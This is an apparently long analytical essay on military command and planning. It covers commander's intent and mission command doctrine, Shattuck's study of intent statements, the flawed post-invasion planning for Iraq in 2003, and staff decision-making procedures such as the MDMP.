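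The coalition also adapted quickly once the ground attack began. The Marines advanced into Kuwait faster than expected on the first day, so General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, brought the main attack forward by about fifteen hours. VII Corps, which led it, had prepared several plans for fighting the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. On the second day its commander chose the plan that assumed the Guard would stay in place, and turned the corps east. Storr was puzzled by how divisions reacted in much less than 36 hours. Part of the answer may be that their staffs had done some of the planning before the battle, by preparing alternatives like these.

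The Gulf War is a poor test of whether faster decisions win. The coalition controlled the air, had much better equipment and faced an army that mostly stayed in its positions, so it would probably have won with slower staffs. Iraq had also given it more than six months to prepare. The war is better evidence that planning and quick adaptation can support each other, because Schwarzkopf and his corps commander could change course quickly only because the forces, supplies and plans they needed were already in place.

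Speed was less useful at the end. On 27 February Schwarzkopf told reporters that the Iraqi army's line of retreat was closed, but much of the Republican Guard was escaping through Basra. President George H. W. Bush ended the attack the next morning, partly because he did not want to seem to be slaughtering a beaten army. Schwarzkopf's headquarters also chose the Iraqi airfield at Safwan for the ceasefire talks, believing that American troops held it, and then had to send troops to take it.

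## Commander's intent and mission command in Western armies since the 1980s

By the time of the Gulf War, the US Army had spent nearly ten years trying to adopt the German practice of letting subordinates decide how to carry out their orders. Its main field manual, FM 100-5, first included the commander's intent in 1982, a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended end state. The statement is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation, so it matters more as the rest of the order becomes useless.

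### Why the armies adopted it

American and British officers expected to defend West Germany against a larger Soviet army. The deep attacks of AirLand Battle, the doctrine in the 1982 manual, would spread units over a wide area, and Soviet jamming could cut them off from their headquarters, so an officer who had to ask permission before acting might get no answer. According to Bolton and Nagl's *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026), General Donn Starry also drew lessons for the new doctrine from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. American forces had tended to centralize decisions during the 1970s, and the failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980 suggested that commanders on the spot needed more authority.

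In Britain, General Sir Nigel Bagnall, who commanded the British corps in West Germany from 1980, pressed for a similar change. He thought his troops were too few to win by holding a fixed line. According to *Mission Command 2.0* (King, 2017), studies of German operations in the Second World War informed the doctrine that Western armies then wrote. If Marco Sigg is right, those armies copied German regulations more than German practice.

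The Americans had also met the idea before. The Army's regulations of 1905 told officers in some circumstances to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". Its 1941 manual, much like the German regulations, threatened more severe censure for inaction than for an error of judgment. But Jörg Muth, whose research King cites, found that West Point taught its cadets mainly conformity up to the 1940s, so an army can evidently have such a rule for decades without training its officers to follow it.

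### The current American doctrine

The U.S. Army's current doctrine is *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). An unofficial list drafted in March 2026 still gives its date as July 2019 (USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team, 2026). Stenson and Crisco (2019) describe it as a revision based on lessons learned since 2012. In the 2012 edition, the Army had used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a system, and many officers took it as a new name for ordinary command and control.

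The U.S. Army now defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". It lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order is the American counterpart of the German directive and particularly stresses the purpose. Disciplined initiative means a subordinate follows the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then acts to achieve the commander's intent and reports when able. Commanders have to accept some risk and support people who make mistakes in good faith.

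An intent statement may have three parts. The last column of the table applies them to an invented operation in which a division must cross a river by dawn.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The broader reason for the operation, in relation to what the higher commander wants | Get the division across before the enemy can form a line on the far bank |
| Key tasks | What the force as a whole must do, whichever unit does it | Secure a crossing that can carry tanks; keep the enemy off the ridge above it |
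| End state | The conditions that should exist afterwards | At dawn the division is crossing and no enemy gun can fire on it directly |

The Army wants commanders to write the statement themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph and deliver it in person if they can. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. William Slim, who led a British army in Burma, said he never wrote a whole operation order during the war but always drafted the intention paragraph himself.

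### A destroyed bridge

Suppose a captain in that operation has orders to seize a road bridge by 3 a.m. Her company arrives at 1.30 and finds the bridge lying in the river.

If the order contained only the task, she has little to guide her. She could occupy the ruins, which would obey the order but serve no purpose, or report the problem and wait. She might also assume that her superiors wanted the bridge to stop the enemy from using it. In that case, the demolition would already have achieved their aim, and she could reasonably withdraw. The division would then arrive at dawn to find no crossing and no troops guarding the bank.

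If she knows the purpose, she starts looking for another place where tanks can cross, and she knows that time is short. If dawn is at 5.30 and engineers need three hours to lay a floating bridge, they have to start by 2.30, so she has an hour to find a site with firm banks and get them there. She reports the demolition at once and sends out patrols while she waits for an answer.

Knowing the purpose still leaves her with a decision if another bridge is standing five miles downstream, in a neighbouring battalion's area. Under the Army's rules, she has to ask whether going there would serve the higher commander's intent, and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. That risk is high in a river crossing, which the Army lists among the operations that may need tighter control because many units have to act together in a short time. If her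 radio works, she should propose the move and let her commander judge it. If she cannot reach anyone and the chance is about to pass, the Army requires her to act.

A staff that had foreseen the demolition could have done better by naming a second crossing site and a time to switch to it, with the engineers already on the road. But such alternatives help only with failures that someone predicted. The stated purpose would also help if the bridge were intact but too weak for tanks, or if the enemy had already left the far bank.

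### How often subordinates understand the intent

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested whether an intent statement does this in a study of four active-duty battalions published in 2000. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write his own order, including his intent. His four company commanders then had a week to plan their part and brief it back to him.

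Shattuck's team next wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its task but could still help achieve the battalion's aim. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders separately said what they would do.

This gave 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53%, matched their intent. Shattuck discounted three of these because the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected answer by accident. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it as broadly right. That left 11 matches, or 34% of the 32 decisions.

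The company commanders who matched had usually worked out where both sides' forces were, referred to the intent statement, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Most of the others did not refer to the statement. Some made tactical errors, waited for more information, or stuck to their assigned task after events elsewhere had made it obsolete. In a few cases the two officers disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

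The 34% figure is based on 32 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 52% even if the answers were independent, and they were not fully independent because each company commander answered twice. Shattuck also had no comparison group working without an intent statement, so he could not show how much the statements helped. He counted agreement on the action, but the Army holds that agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on how to reach it, so some of the mismatches may have been good ways of achieving the aim.

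The result still casts some doubt on the claim that planning leaves people with a shared purpose, because these officers had just spent two weeks planning from the same order and had briefed one another in person. Shattuck also did not find that those who had served together longer, in some cases for 21 months, understood each other better.

Part of the trouble is how commanders write their statements of intent. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck quotes a long one by a brigade commander on exercise in California, who was proud of it although most of it told each battalion what to do. When a battalion commander later asked about his mission, the brigade commander told him to get one thing right or the neighbouring force would not get through. Shattuck thought this answer expressed the intent more clearly than the written statement.

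### Preaching delegation and practising control

The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) praises the new manual as the best guide so far, but objects that it does nothing about the Army's increasingly detailed style of command. Eitan Shamir reached a similar view in a 2011 book on the American, British and Israeli armies. According to King, Shamir found that American and British forces had largely failed to practise mission command on operations over three decades.

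The rules give commanders a reason to hold on to decisions, because a commander who delegates authority remains solely responsible for what subordinates do with it. If a lieutenant's bold move fails, the colonel answers for it too, while a colonel who controls everything and gets a mediocre result may never have to explain himself. The doctrine's wording makes such tight control hard to challenge, because a commander who delegates almost nothing can say that this was appropriate to the situation.

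Hill and Niemi (2017) argue in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that the doctrine starts with a bias towards decentralizing and does not teach officers how to decide who should hold control. The 2019 edition partly addresses this by listing factors to consider, including the unit's training and cohesion, the level of risk and the need to coordinate. It gives no method for weighing these factors when they conflict, as they would for an inexperienced unit with no radio contact.

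Hill and Niemi are right that more freedom is not always better. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders an axis of advance and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and told them not to ask for reinforcements. At one point a brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of a strong controlling hand. The elder Moltke had drawn the same lesson from Steinmetz's conduct in 1870.

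### Video links, drones and the war in Ukraine

Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) treat technology as both a help and a hindrance to mission command. In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, they scored doctrine, technology and operations in the US forces from 1989 to 1993 by whether they favoured mission command. They read the 1993 revision of FM 100-5 as a correction in favour of delegation.

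Drones have made it much more tempting for senior commanders to interfere. In the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, the Russia specialist Roger McDermott writes that a brigade commander can now watch live what only a platoon or company commander would once have seen, and can send instructions almost at once. But he cannot tell from a symbol on the screen whether the company's leader has slept in two days or whether the soldiers trust their replacements. McDermott compares this with an episode from 1915, when the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin received an order to hold a position hours after his regiment had begun to withdraw from it. His division then reprimanded him in writing. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of what he had done and that headquarters had written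 the reprimand mainly to protect itself.

As in the German debate over radio, a faster link would have delivered Svechin's order in time but given headquarters little information about the state of his regiment. Jamming can also cut the link, and officers used to constant direction will have had little practice acting without it.

Assessments of the war in Ukraine mostly favour delegation, but the evidence is mixed. Bolton and Nagl, writing for the US Army War College, report that new software helped Ukrainian units at Bakhmut decentralize decisions and act on their own initiative, while centralized command held back Russian units with similar tools. They add that a shared digital map called Delta has helped Ukrainian forces decide faster, and they recommend giving junior leaders more of this kind of information. They conclude that each year of the war has confirmed the principles of mission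 command, "either by their observance or omission". In that form, the claim is as hard to test as Boyd's theory of the loop. It also fits poorly with the battle of Avdiivka, because the Russians took the town in early 2024 by massing far larger forces and accepting much higher casualties, which shows that a centralized army can win if it will accept heavy enough losses.

Ukraine is also an imperfect example of the method. It began moving from Soviet habits towards NATO-style mission command after 2014, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's New Generals Battle the Old System*, but critics there still describe rigid orders from above and the replacement of officers who object. Meduza's *Why Ukraine's military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, after leaving his post, accused the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, of meddling in field commanders' decisions.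 Fedorov was a party to the quarrel, so his account is not neutral. But if such critics are even partly right, the Ukrainian and Russian armies both struggle to delegate, though to different degrees.

### Shared or delegated command

King (2019) argues in *Command in the Twenty-First Century* that the debate over how much to delegate is out of date. In his account, mission command in the twentieth century meant letting individual officers improvise on immediate tactical tasks. Rommel, for example, drove through France in 1940 while his superiors often had little idea where he was. Modern operations involve more kinds of forces, allies and political limits, so one officer's local decision can disrupt many others. King calls the result "collective command", in which commanders, deputies and staffs at several levels form a close professional team and keep their decisions aligned.

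One of his main cases is Stanley McChrystal, who led American special operations forces in Iraq from 2003 to 2008. Officers used to wake him to approve urgent missions. He usually knew only what the officer had just told him, and concluded that his approval was "a rubber stamp that slowed the process". He let local commanders decide, and built what he called shared consciousness across the organization so that they could decide well.

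Several generals rejected the theory when King put it to them, including James Mattis, whose division in 2003 is King's other main case from Iraq. Mattis and David Petraeus insisted that command belongs to one person, and one of them warned that the enemy would outmaneuver a commander who made decisions in boards. The British general Rupert Smith accepted that the change might be happening but thought it shouldn't be. *Collective Command* (Klitmøller and Obling, 2021) also challenges King's claim of a radical change. King himself advises caution about generalizing from McChrystal's unusual force and about trusting a general's account of his own success.

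McChrystal's case seems to support delegation more than King allows. McChrystal delegated the decision and shared the information needed to make it, and the two changes worked together. King's argument is stronger as a warning that a one-sentence statement of intent is no longer enough where many units depend on one another. The captain at the river would also need to know what the neighbouring battalion was doing.

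### What has to exist beforehand

The Army holds that a subordinate's freedom should depend on demonstrated competence. The withdrawal of Svechin's regiment on the night of 29 August 1915 shows why competence matters. The regiment had to pull back in confusion with its communications disrupted, and his battalion commanders organized the move so well that he mostly watched. Less capable officers with the same freedom might have lost the regiment.

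Officers also need common training, so that they use words the same way and approach problems alike. According to King, the Israeli army did well with a loose, personal style of command up to 1973, but poorly later in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. Shamir and Uzi Ben-Shalom blamed weak officer education. Commanders acted on their own understanding of events instead of the mission, and their superiors often lost faith in the method and went back to close control.

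Trust takes the longest to build, and the Army acknowledges that there are few shortcuts. It tells commanders to give mission orders in training, where mistakes do less harm, and to step in only to prevent serious trouble. This gives subordinates practice and shows commanders whom they can rely on. Subordinates must also trust their commanders, because few people will depart from an order if they expect to be punished for a bad result.

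A subordinate may misunderstand the commander's intent, so commanders need to check. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he wanted Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the enemy's resources damaged. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, which Grant had not spelled out when describing Sherman's task.

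Sherman's answer showed that he understood how his campaign served the overall plan. Shattuck's company commanders had also briefed their plans back, but when the situation changed, most still made different choices from the ones their superiors expected. Shattuck therefore recommended turning his experiment into a regular exercise. A staff officer invents a few events that the plan does not cover, records the commander and each subordinate reasoning aloud about them, and then plays the recordings to the whole group. The exercise needs only a video camera and an existing order. Shattuck found that Army schools at the time had students write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in interpreting someone else's after the situation had changed.

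## Iraq in 2003: a detailed invasion plan and little planning for what followed

Mission command depends on soldiers knowing the end state their commander wants, and the American plan for invading Iraq had an ambitious one. General Tommy Franks ran Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. In December 2001 he told President George W. Bush that the operation should leave Iraq with a representative government, the ability to defend its borders and keep order, and no weapons of mass destruction. He divided the operation into four phases and expected Phase IV, the period after the main fighting, to last "years, not months". This account comes from *After Saddam* (2008), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Army.

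Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, ordered the planning on 27 November 2001. The National Security Archive's *The Iraq War -- Part I* (2010) describes talking points for a meeting between Rumsfeld and Franks that month, which already touched on who would rule Iraq afterwards. Franks and his staff spent more than 15 months reworking Central Command's 1998 plan for war with Iraq. By August 2002 Franks expected the main fighting to take up to 90 days.

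The invasion began in March 2003, and Baghdad fell about three weeks later, on 9 April. Looters then wrecked much of what the bombers had carefully spared. The Iraqi police and army had gone home, and the American troops had no orders to stop the looting. An insurgency soon began. In November 2006 about 144,000 American troops were still in Iraq, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*.

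### Four attempts to prepare for the aftermath

After a bombing campaign against Iraq in 1998, Anthony Zinni, the Marine general who ran Central Command before Franks, noticed that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. At the end of June 1999 he held Desert Crossing, a seminar-style war game for more than 70 people. According to the Hoover Institution, the State and Defense departments, the CIA and the National Security Council took part. The participants expected rival groups to fight for power and the country to split along religious or ethnic lines. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), an introduction to the declassified papers, adds that they doubted whether even secure borders and restored order would be enough if the new government looked weak or subservient to outsiders.

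Zinni asked several civilian departments to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, but he said they were not interested. He retired in 2000. When war looked likely, he called his old headquarters to recommend Desert Crossing and was told nobody there had heard of it. Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, remembered that planners had considered its conclusions but rejected them because they called for a larger force. Both accounts may be true of different officers, but the game did not change the plan in either one.

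The State Department's Future of Iraq Project was much bigger. From July 2002 Tom Warrick, an official in the department's Near East bureau, organised Iraqis into 17 working groups on subjects such as justice, oil, water and defence. They wrote more than 2,000 pages in 13 volumes. The US government's special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction later called the result the "most rigorous assessment" the government had made before the war, but not an operational plan. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, quoted this verdict in its 2016 report.

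The volumes set no priorities and assigned no tasks, so someone would have had to turn them into a plan. The State Department could not officially brief other departments on the project until October 2002, reportedly because of concern that they would see it as an attempt to undermine support for the war. Jay Garner, the retired general chosen to run the reconstruction, first heard of it in late February 2003, when Warrick presented some findings at a conference. Garner hired Warrick, but three days later Rumsfeld told Garner to let him go, saying the decision came from too high a level for Rumsfeld to overturn. *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project* (Hassen, 2006) notes that State Department experts had also warned Central Command about the lack of plans for security after the war.

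Terrill and Crane (2003), two researchers at the Army War College, studied earlier American occupations and asked what one in Iraq would require. Their report, *Reconstructing Iraq*, warned that military success would be "ephemeral" without time, manpower and money for reconstruction. It listed 135 tasks in four stages and marked 35 as critical, meaning that the mission could fail if the military did not deal with them at once. In the first six months, soldiers would have to do 70 of the tasks alone and share another 28 with civilians, nearly three-quarters of the list. The report appeared only about a month before the invasion. At the conference where Garner met Warrick, Central Command's representatives still said the military would remove Saddam but would not be responsible for security afterwards.

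The most useful warning came from planners at the headquarters that commanded the ground troops, under Lieutenant General David McKiernan. They had set up a red team, a group that looks for flaws in a plan. By mid-February 2003, some of the planners had concluded that the invasion would break every means the regime used to control the country, and that American aims would be in the greatest danger just after it collapsed. They wanted to plan for controlling the borders, decide which sites to protect immediately and set aside enough forces to restore control.

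McKiernan heard the briefing but did not change the invasion plan. He considered the Iraqi army the greatest immediate threat, and he did not have enough troops to prepare for both problems. But he let the planners write a follow-on plan, Eclipse II, and they shared each draft with the corps that would have to carry it out. They had revised it 15 times by mid-March and released the final draft for comment on 12 April, three days after Baghdad fell.

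### Assumptions about police and ministries

Eclipse II reached the right people, but it still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep local services running and that the existing legal system could help keep order. The planners also assumed an effective local police force when they calculated how many brigades they needed for security. They included only the units already available, so the calculation could not show how many more to request.

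Officials in Washington made a similar assumption about the ministries. They expected to remove each minister and some senior members of the Ba'ath Party, Saddam's ruling party, and to find the rest of the staff still at work. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army corps that advanced on Baghdad, said afterwards that when the Americans removed the regime, "everything below it fell apart". The people who ran the water plants and the electricity grid, he said, had gone home.

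RAND's researchers thought these assumptions were no less reasonable than gloomier ones, and mainly blamed officials for not planning for the possibility that the assumptions were wrong. That judgment seems too generous about public order, since Desert Crossing had predicted bloodshed between factions and looters had stripped shops in Panama City when American troops invaded in 1989. The government did plan in detail for a humanitarian disaster, with more than a million refugees and widespread hunger, but the disaster never happened.

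The politics of the war made the assumptions hard to challenge. Supporters of the invasion argued that the aftermath would be manageable and opponents argued that it would not, so an official who predicted a long and expensive occupation could easily sound like an opponent. The British government did little better, relying on the Americans to run a well-organized operation with United Nations approval in a "relatively benign security environment", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chilcot's Verdict on the Iraq War*. MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) reports that Tony Blair, the prime minister, recognized that the aftermath mattered but did not press Bush for definite assurances about it.

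### A reconstruction office created eight weeks before the war

Bush apparently decided in October 2002 to put the Defense Department in charge of post-war Iraq. Several countries and American agencies had divided the work of reconstruction in Afghanistan, and he wanted one department to be responsible for Iraq. But he did not sign the directive until 20 January 2003. None of the officials RAND interviewed could explain the delay. Some suspected that naming someone to run post-war Iraq would have undercut the negotiations at the United Nations. Planning openly for the aftermath would have suggested that the decision for war was already made, so Pentagon officials had given their Iraq planning office a deliberately vague name, the Office of Special Plans.

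The new organization was the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance, or ORHA, under Garner, who had led a relief operation in Iraq after the 1991 war. He was told that he would mostly be coordinating other people's plans, but he first had to find desks, telephones and staff. Government departments were slow to lend him people. At the February conference his office presented teams of advisers for 23 ministries, but 17 of the 23 teams had only an interim chief. He thought he needed at least 300 people before leaving for the Gulf, but he left with 151.

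The soldiers in Kuwait were not expecting ORHA's staff. McKiernan did not want a mostly civilian office inside his headquarters, so ORHA moved into the Kuwait Hilton, about 45 minutes away. Garner had planned to start work in Basra, in the south, once troops secured it. In the second week of March, McKiernan told him that most of the army would go straight to Baghdad, which made much of Garner's plan useless before the invasion began. ORHA then waited in Kuwait while looters emptied the ministries it was supposed to advise. Garner reached Baghdad on 21 April. Three days later, Rumsfeld told him that Bush intended to appoint L. Paul Bremer, a retired diplomat, as permanent envoy.

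The military had its own improvised planning group. At an exercise in December 2002, a retired general asked what the military would do in Phase IV, and nobody had a ready answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up Task Force IV to find one. It had 58 staff positions, and its political adviser was an officer whose expertise was in China. On 21 February the task force sent ten questions up the chain of command, including who would control the money, what law would apply, and what to do with the Iraqi army and the prisons. It received no answers. McKiernan disbanded it in late March, after about ten weeks.

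Officials also expected reconstruction to cost little. The special inspector general's office (SIGIR) testified to Congress that the pre-war estimate was $2.4 billion. The programme eventually grew to 25 times that.

### The argument over troop numbers

On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the occupation would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, called this estimate "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order after the war would take more troops than winning it. Many people inside the military had reached figures closer to Shinseki's:

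| Who | Troops | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Zinni's plan | 400,000 | Invasion and early security |
| First version of the plan under Franks | 385,000 | Invasion |
| Franks to Bush, August 2002 | Up to 250,000 | End of the main fighting |
| Task Force IV to Shinseki, February 2003 | 300,000–500,000 | Occupation |
| Force that Rumsfeld approved | About 160,000 | Invasion |
| Administration's aim for autumn 2003 | 30,000–40,000 | Occupation |

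Wolfowitz's intuition was wrong because the two jobs depend on different things. The force needed to beat an army depends on how large and how good that army is. The force needed to keep order depends mostly on how many people and places there are to protect. In Kosovo, NATO had begun with about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Applied to Iraq's 25 million people, this gives

25,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 500,000 soldiers.

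RAND estimated that the Americans could provide at most 15,000 soldiers for active security in Baghdad, a city of 6.2 million people. That was about 2.4 soldiers per 1,000 residents. At Kosovo's ratio, Baghdad alone would have needed 124,000.

The ratio is only a rough guide. RAND's comparison gives 3.5 per 1,000 for the American intervention in Haiti in the 1990s, and the right number depends on terrain, neighbouring countries and how many people resist. Half a million soldiers was roughly the entire active US Army. Shinseki's forecast was better than Wolfowitz's, but it implied that the United States could hardly occupy Iraq properly without a great deal of help from allies.

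Franks had originally allowed for some of this by planning for troops to keep arriving after the fighting until the coalition had achieved its end state, and subordinate commanders were relying on that. But when American forces entered Baghdad, he and Rumsfeld halted the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements without asking the planning staffs. The reinforcements were still needed, even though the quick victory had made the invasion timetable obsolete. The previous August, Franks had warned Bush about "catastrophic success", a collapse so fast that nobody would be ready for the aftermath.

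### The orders of May 2003

Bremer arrived in Baghdad on 12 May to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, which had the full powers of an occupying government. Within two weeks he issued two orders that departed from the little planning that had been done.

In March, shortly before the invasion, Bush had approved guidance from the staff of the National Security Council that called for removing about 25,000 full members of the Ba'ath Party from a public payroll of some two million, a little over 1%. No one would automatically lose a job just for being a member. Bremer's first order, on 16 May, banned the party's top four ranks from public employment. It also removed full members of any rank from the top three layers of management in each ministry. Garner's advisers needed the managers who had stayed at work.

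The March guidance also called for the regular army to stay in its barracks and help with rebuilding, because demobilizing it at once would put hundreds of thousands of men out of work. Task Force IV and the Office of Special Plans had made similar recommendations. Bremer dissolved the army on 23 May.

Most Iraqi units had dispersed during the fighting, and Bremer's defenders argue that the army had already dissolved itself. But the reason for keeping the army still applied, and the Americans could have tried to call the soldiers back and pay them. Unusually, several planning groups had agreed about the army. Their agreement had little effect because Bremer could override the guidance that recorded it, and he had taken no part in the discussions behind it.

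### Was the planning neglected, ignored or beside the point?

The most common explanation, that nobody planned properly, fits the people who controlled the troops but not the US government as a whole, which had produced thousands of pages on postwar Iraq. Chilcot called British preparations "wholly inadequate", and SIGIR's *Hard Lessons* (2009) calls the American ones "blinkered and disjointed". Franks wrote in his memoirs that officials in Washington should handle the aftermath while he handled the war. Central Command finished its detailed reconstruction plan only at the end of April, and had no extra forces to carry it out.

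RAND's researchers concluded that many agencies had planned but nobody had combined their work into something people could act on. Nora Bensahel, the study's lead author, made the same argument in a journal article, *Mission Not Accomplished* (Bensahel 2006), so the article does not independently confirm the study. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews with officials who had reason to blame other departments, but the dates and staff numbers support RAND's conclusion well. "Ignored" is too simple a word for some of what happened. McKiernan listened to his red team and decided, with the troops he had, to take the risk after the battle rather than during it. The people who might have given him more troops were in Washington, and nobody on his staff raised the matter with him again after the February briefing.

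Others doubt that any plan could have rescued the policy. Thomas Blanton, who directs the archive that obtained the Desert Crossing papers, told CBS News that the war game suggested Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops on the ground. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, finds Chilcot rather optimistic about how much detailed planning can achieve under such uncertainty. The Iraq Inquiry itself concluded only that better preparation could have reduced some of the risks, not that it would have prevented what happened between 2003 and 2009.

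The Desert Crossing seminar game recorded what informed people expected, which does not establish what 400,000 troops would have achieved. The argument that better planning would not have helped is strongest for the long-term aim of a democratic government in Iraq. The Desert Crossing report considered that unfeasible, and no staff work on police or electricity would have changed it. The argument is much weaker for April 2003, because guarding the main ministries, or letting the reinforcements already on their way continue, did not require a solution to Iraq's politics. Blair told the Chilcot inquiry that the lack of post-war planning was easy to see with hindsight. According to Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report*, the inquiry answered that the conclusions Blair later reached "did not require the benefit of hindsight".

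If the sceptics are right, the planning was still worth doing, because it might have persuaded leaders to change their aim or not to invade. Zinni used it that way when he publicly opposed the war in October 2002, five months before it began. But planning can only have that effect if the people deciding whether to invade hear the results, and by then State Department officials found that raising postwar difficulties made them look disloyal.

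### Planners who would not do the work

The officers who planned the invasion also carried it out. Division staffs joined the planning in the summer of 2002, so by March 2003 they knew the routes, the supply problems and one another. But responsibility for the occupation changed hands repeatedly. V Corps, Wallace's headquarters, learned only around the start of the war that it would command the troops afterwards, and had to reorganize for that role while fighting its way to Baghdad. Franks retired in the summer of 2003. Few of Garner's people stayed on to work for Bremer. When Task Force IV broke up, some of its officers took their hard drives with them, and no office kept or studied the documents.

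Each handover lost some of the benefits of planning, because a successor can inherit a list of 135 tasks but not the arguments that produced it or the habit of working with the people who have to carry out the tasks. Acting on the written plans also required someone who could commit troops and money, and neither the exiles in Warrick's working groups nor the researchers at the War College could do so. Feith, the Pentagon official who oversaw the Office of Special Plans, told SIGIR that the United States had improvised almost every large reconstruction since the Second World War. Later American doctrine tried to correct this weakness.

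A plan can survive being handed to new people. Frederick Morgan's staff planned the Normandy landings before anyone had chosen a supreme commander, and Montgomery then rebuilt their plan around a larger force. But he saw the plan five months before the landings, and many of the officers who had written it stayed on to work for Eisenhower. In Iraq, Bremer ordered the army dissolved only about two weeks after his appointment was announced.

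Plans written by the people who will carry them out can still fail. McKiernan's planners belonged to the headquarters responsible for the first months of the occupation, yet they assumed that there would be a police force. Commanders who plan their own operation may also define it too narrowly. Franks treated the fall of the regime as the natural end of his job, although the end state he had described to Bush in 2001 would take years longer to reach.

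## Staff planning methods from the 1990s to the present

Many of the officers who planned the invasion of Iraq had learned to plan with the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP), the US Army's seven-step staff procedure for producing a plan and orders. Other Western armies teach closely related procedures. Critics have long complained that the MDMP is too slow and assumes that planners already understand the problem. Researchers have tested faster methods in experiments. In 2010, after years of trouble in Iraq, the Army added a method called operational design for unclear problems.

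### The seven steps

Suppose a battalion receives an order at noon to open a mountain road for a supply convoy by noon the next day. The road crosses a bridge below a ridge held by about sixty enemy soldiers with mortars. The companies have to set off at midnight.

1. Receipt of mission: the commander alerts the staff, divides up the time and sends the companies a warning order so that they can fuel their vehicles and rest.
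2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order requires, including tasks that it leaves out. Someone has to check, for example, whether the bridge can carry loaded trucks.
3. Course of action development: the staff sketches several broad ways of doing the job. The battalion could drive up the road behind its engineers, climb the ridge on foot at night, or come round behind it on a forest track.
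4. Course of action analysis, or wargaming: the staff plays each option through move by move, with one officer acting for the enemy. The column on the road stops under mortar fire at the bridge. The climb takes five hours, so the infantry arrive before dawn. After a week of rain, the forest track is too soft for vehicles.
5. Comparison: the staff scores the options on speed, likely casualties and so on.
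6. Approval: the commander chooses the night climb.
7. Orders production: the staff writes the order and briefs the people who will carry it out.

The staff should also prepare for departures from the plan. A branch is an alternative for a change during the operation. For example, if the bridge proves too weak, the engineers lay a portable one beside it. A sequel covers what the battalion does after the operation, such as garrisoning the valley. A decision point is the time or place at which the commander has to choose, and planners find it by counting back from a deadline. If the engineers need five hours and the convoy is due at noon, the commander must decide by 7 a.m., so a patrol has to inspect the bridge before then.

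A headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. With twelve hours between the order and the march, the battalion staff takes four and leaves the companies eight. A company commander who follows the same rule takes 2 hours 40 minutes and leaves the platoons 5 hours 20 minutes. The rule protects time for reconnaissance and rehearsal, but four hours is very little time to compare three options properly.

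### Why staffs skip steps

In the foreword to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook, trainers report that units had lost much of their ability to carry out the full procedure and often omitted steps when time was short. Officers get little help in deciding which steps to omit. According to Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, one commercial guide for staff officers has 16 pages on mission analysis and two on planning with limited time.

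Some of the steps had also become a formality. John Schmitt, a former Marine captain, recalls in ShadowBox Training's *RPD* that comparing courses of action was "all a kabuki dance". The staff followed an unwritten rule of presenting its preferred option as the middle one. In one exercise, the battalion commander picked the outlandish option instead, hoping to surprise the enemy, and the battalion did badly.

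The psychologist Gary Klein, who later collected statements of commander's intent, had studied how fire commanders decide and found that they rarely compared options. They recognized the kind of situation they were in, thought of one plausible response and imagined carrying it out. They looked for another only if they could see it failing. In 1999, Schmitt and Klein's *A Recognitional Planning Model* turned this into a procedure for staffs. The commander names a preferred course of action at the start, and the staff spends its time working out the details, wargaming it and looking for flaws. If the staff finds a fatal flaw or a clearly better idea, it goes back and reconsiders the course of action.

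### Experiments on faster planning

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer with a doctorate in psychology, built on their model. The Swedish army's procedure had 21 steps and required officers to produce at least two options for the enemy and three for themselves. Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, objected that officers spent too little time understanding the situation and too much on detailed alternatives that could not capture a fight in which each side keeps reacting to the other. In his method, Planning Under Time-pressure, the staff normally develops one option. They also write down criteria for success and prepare for later decisions.

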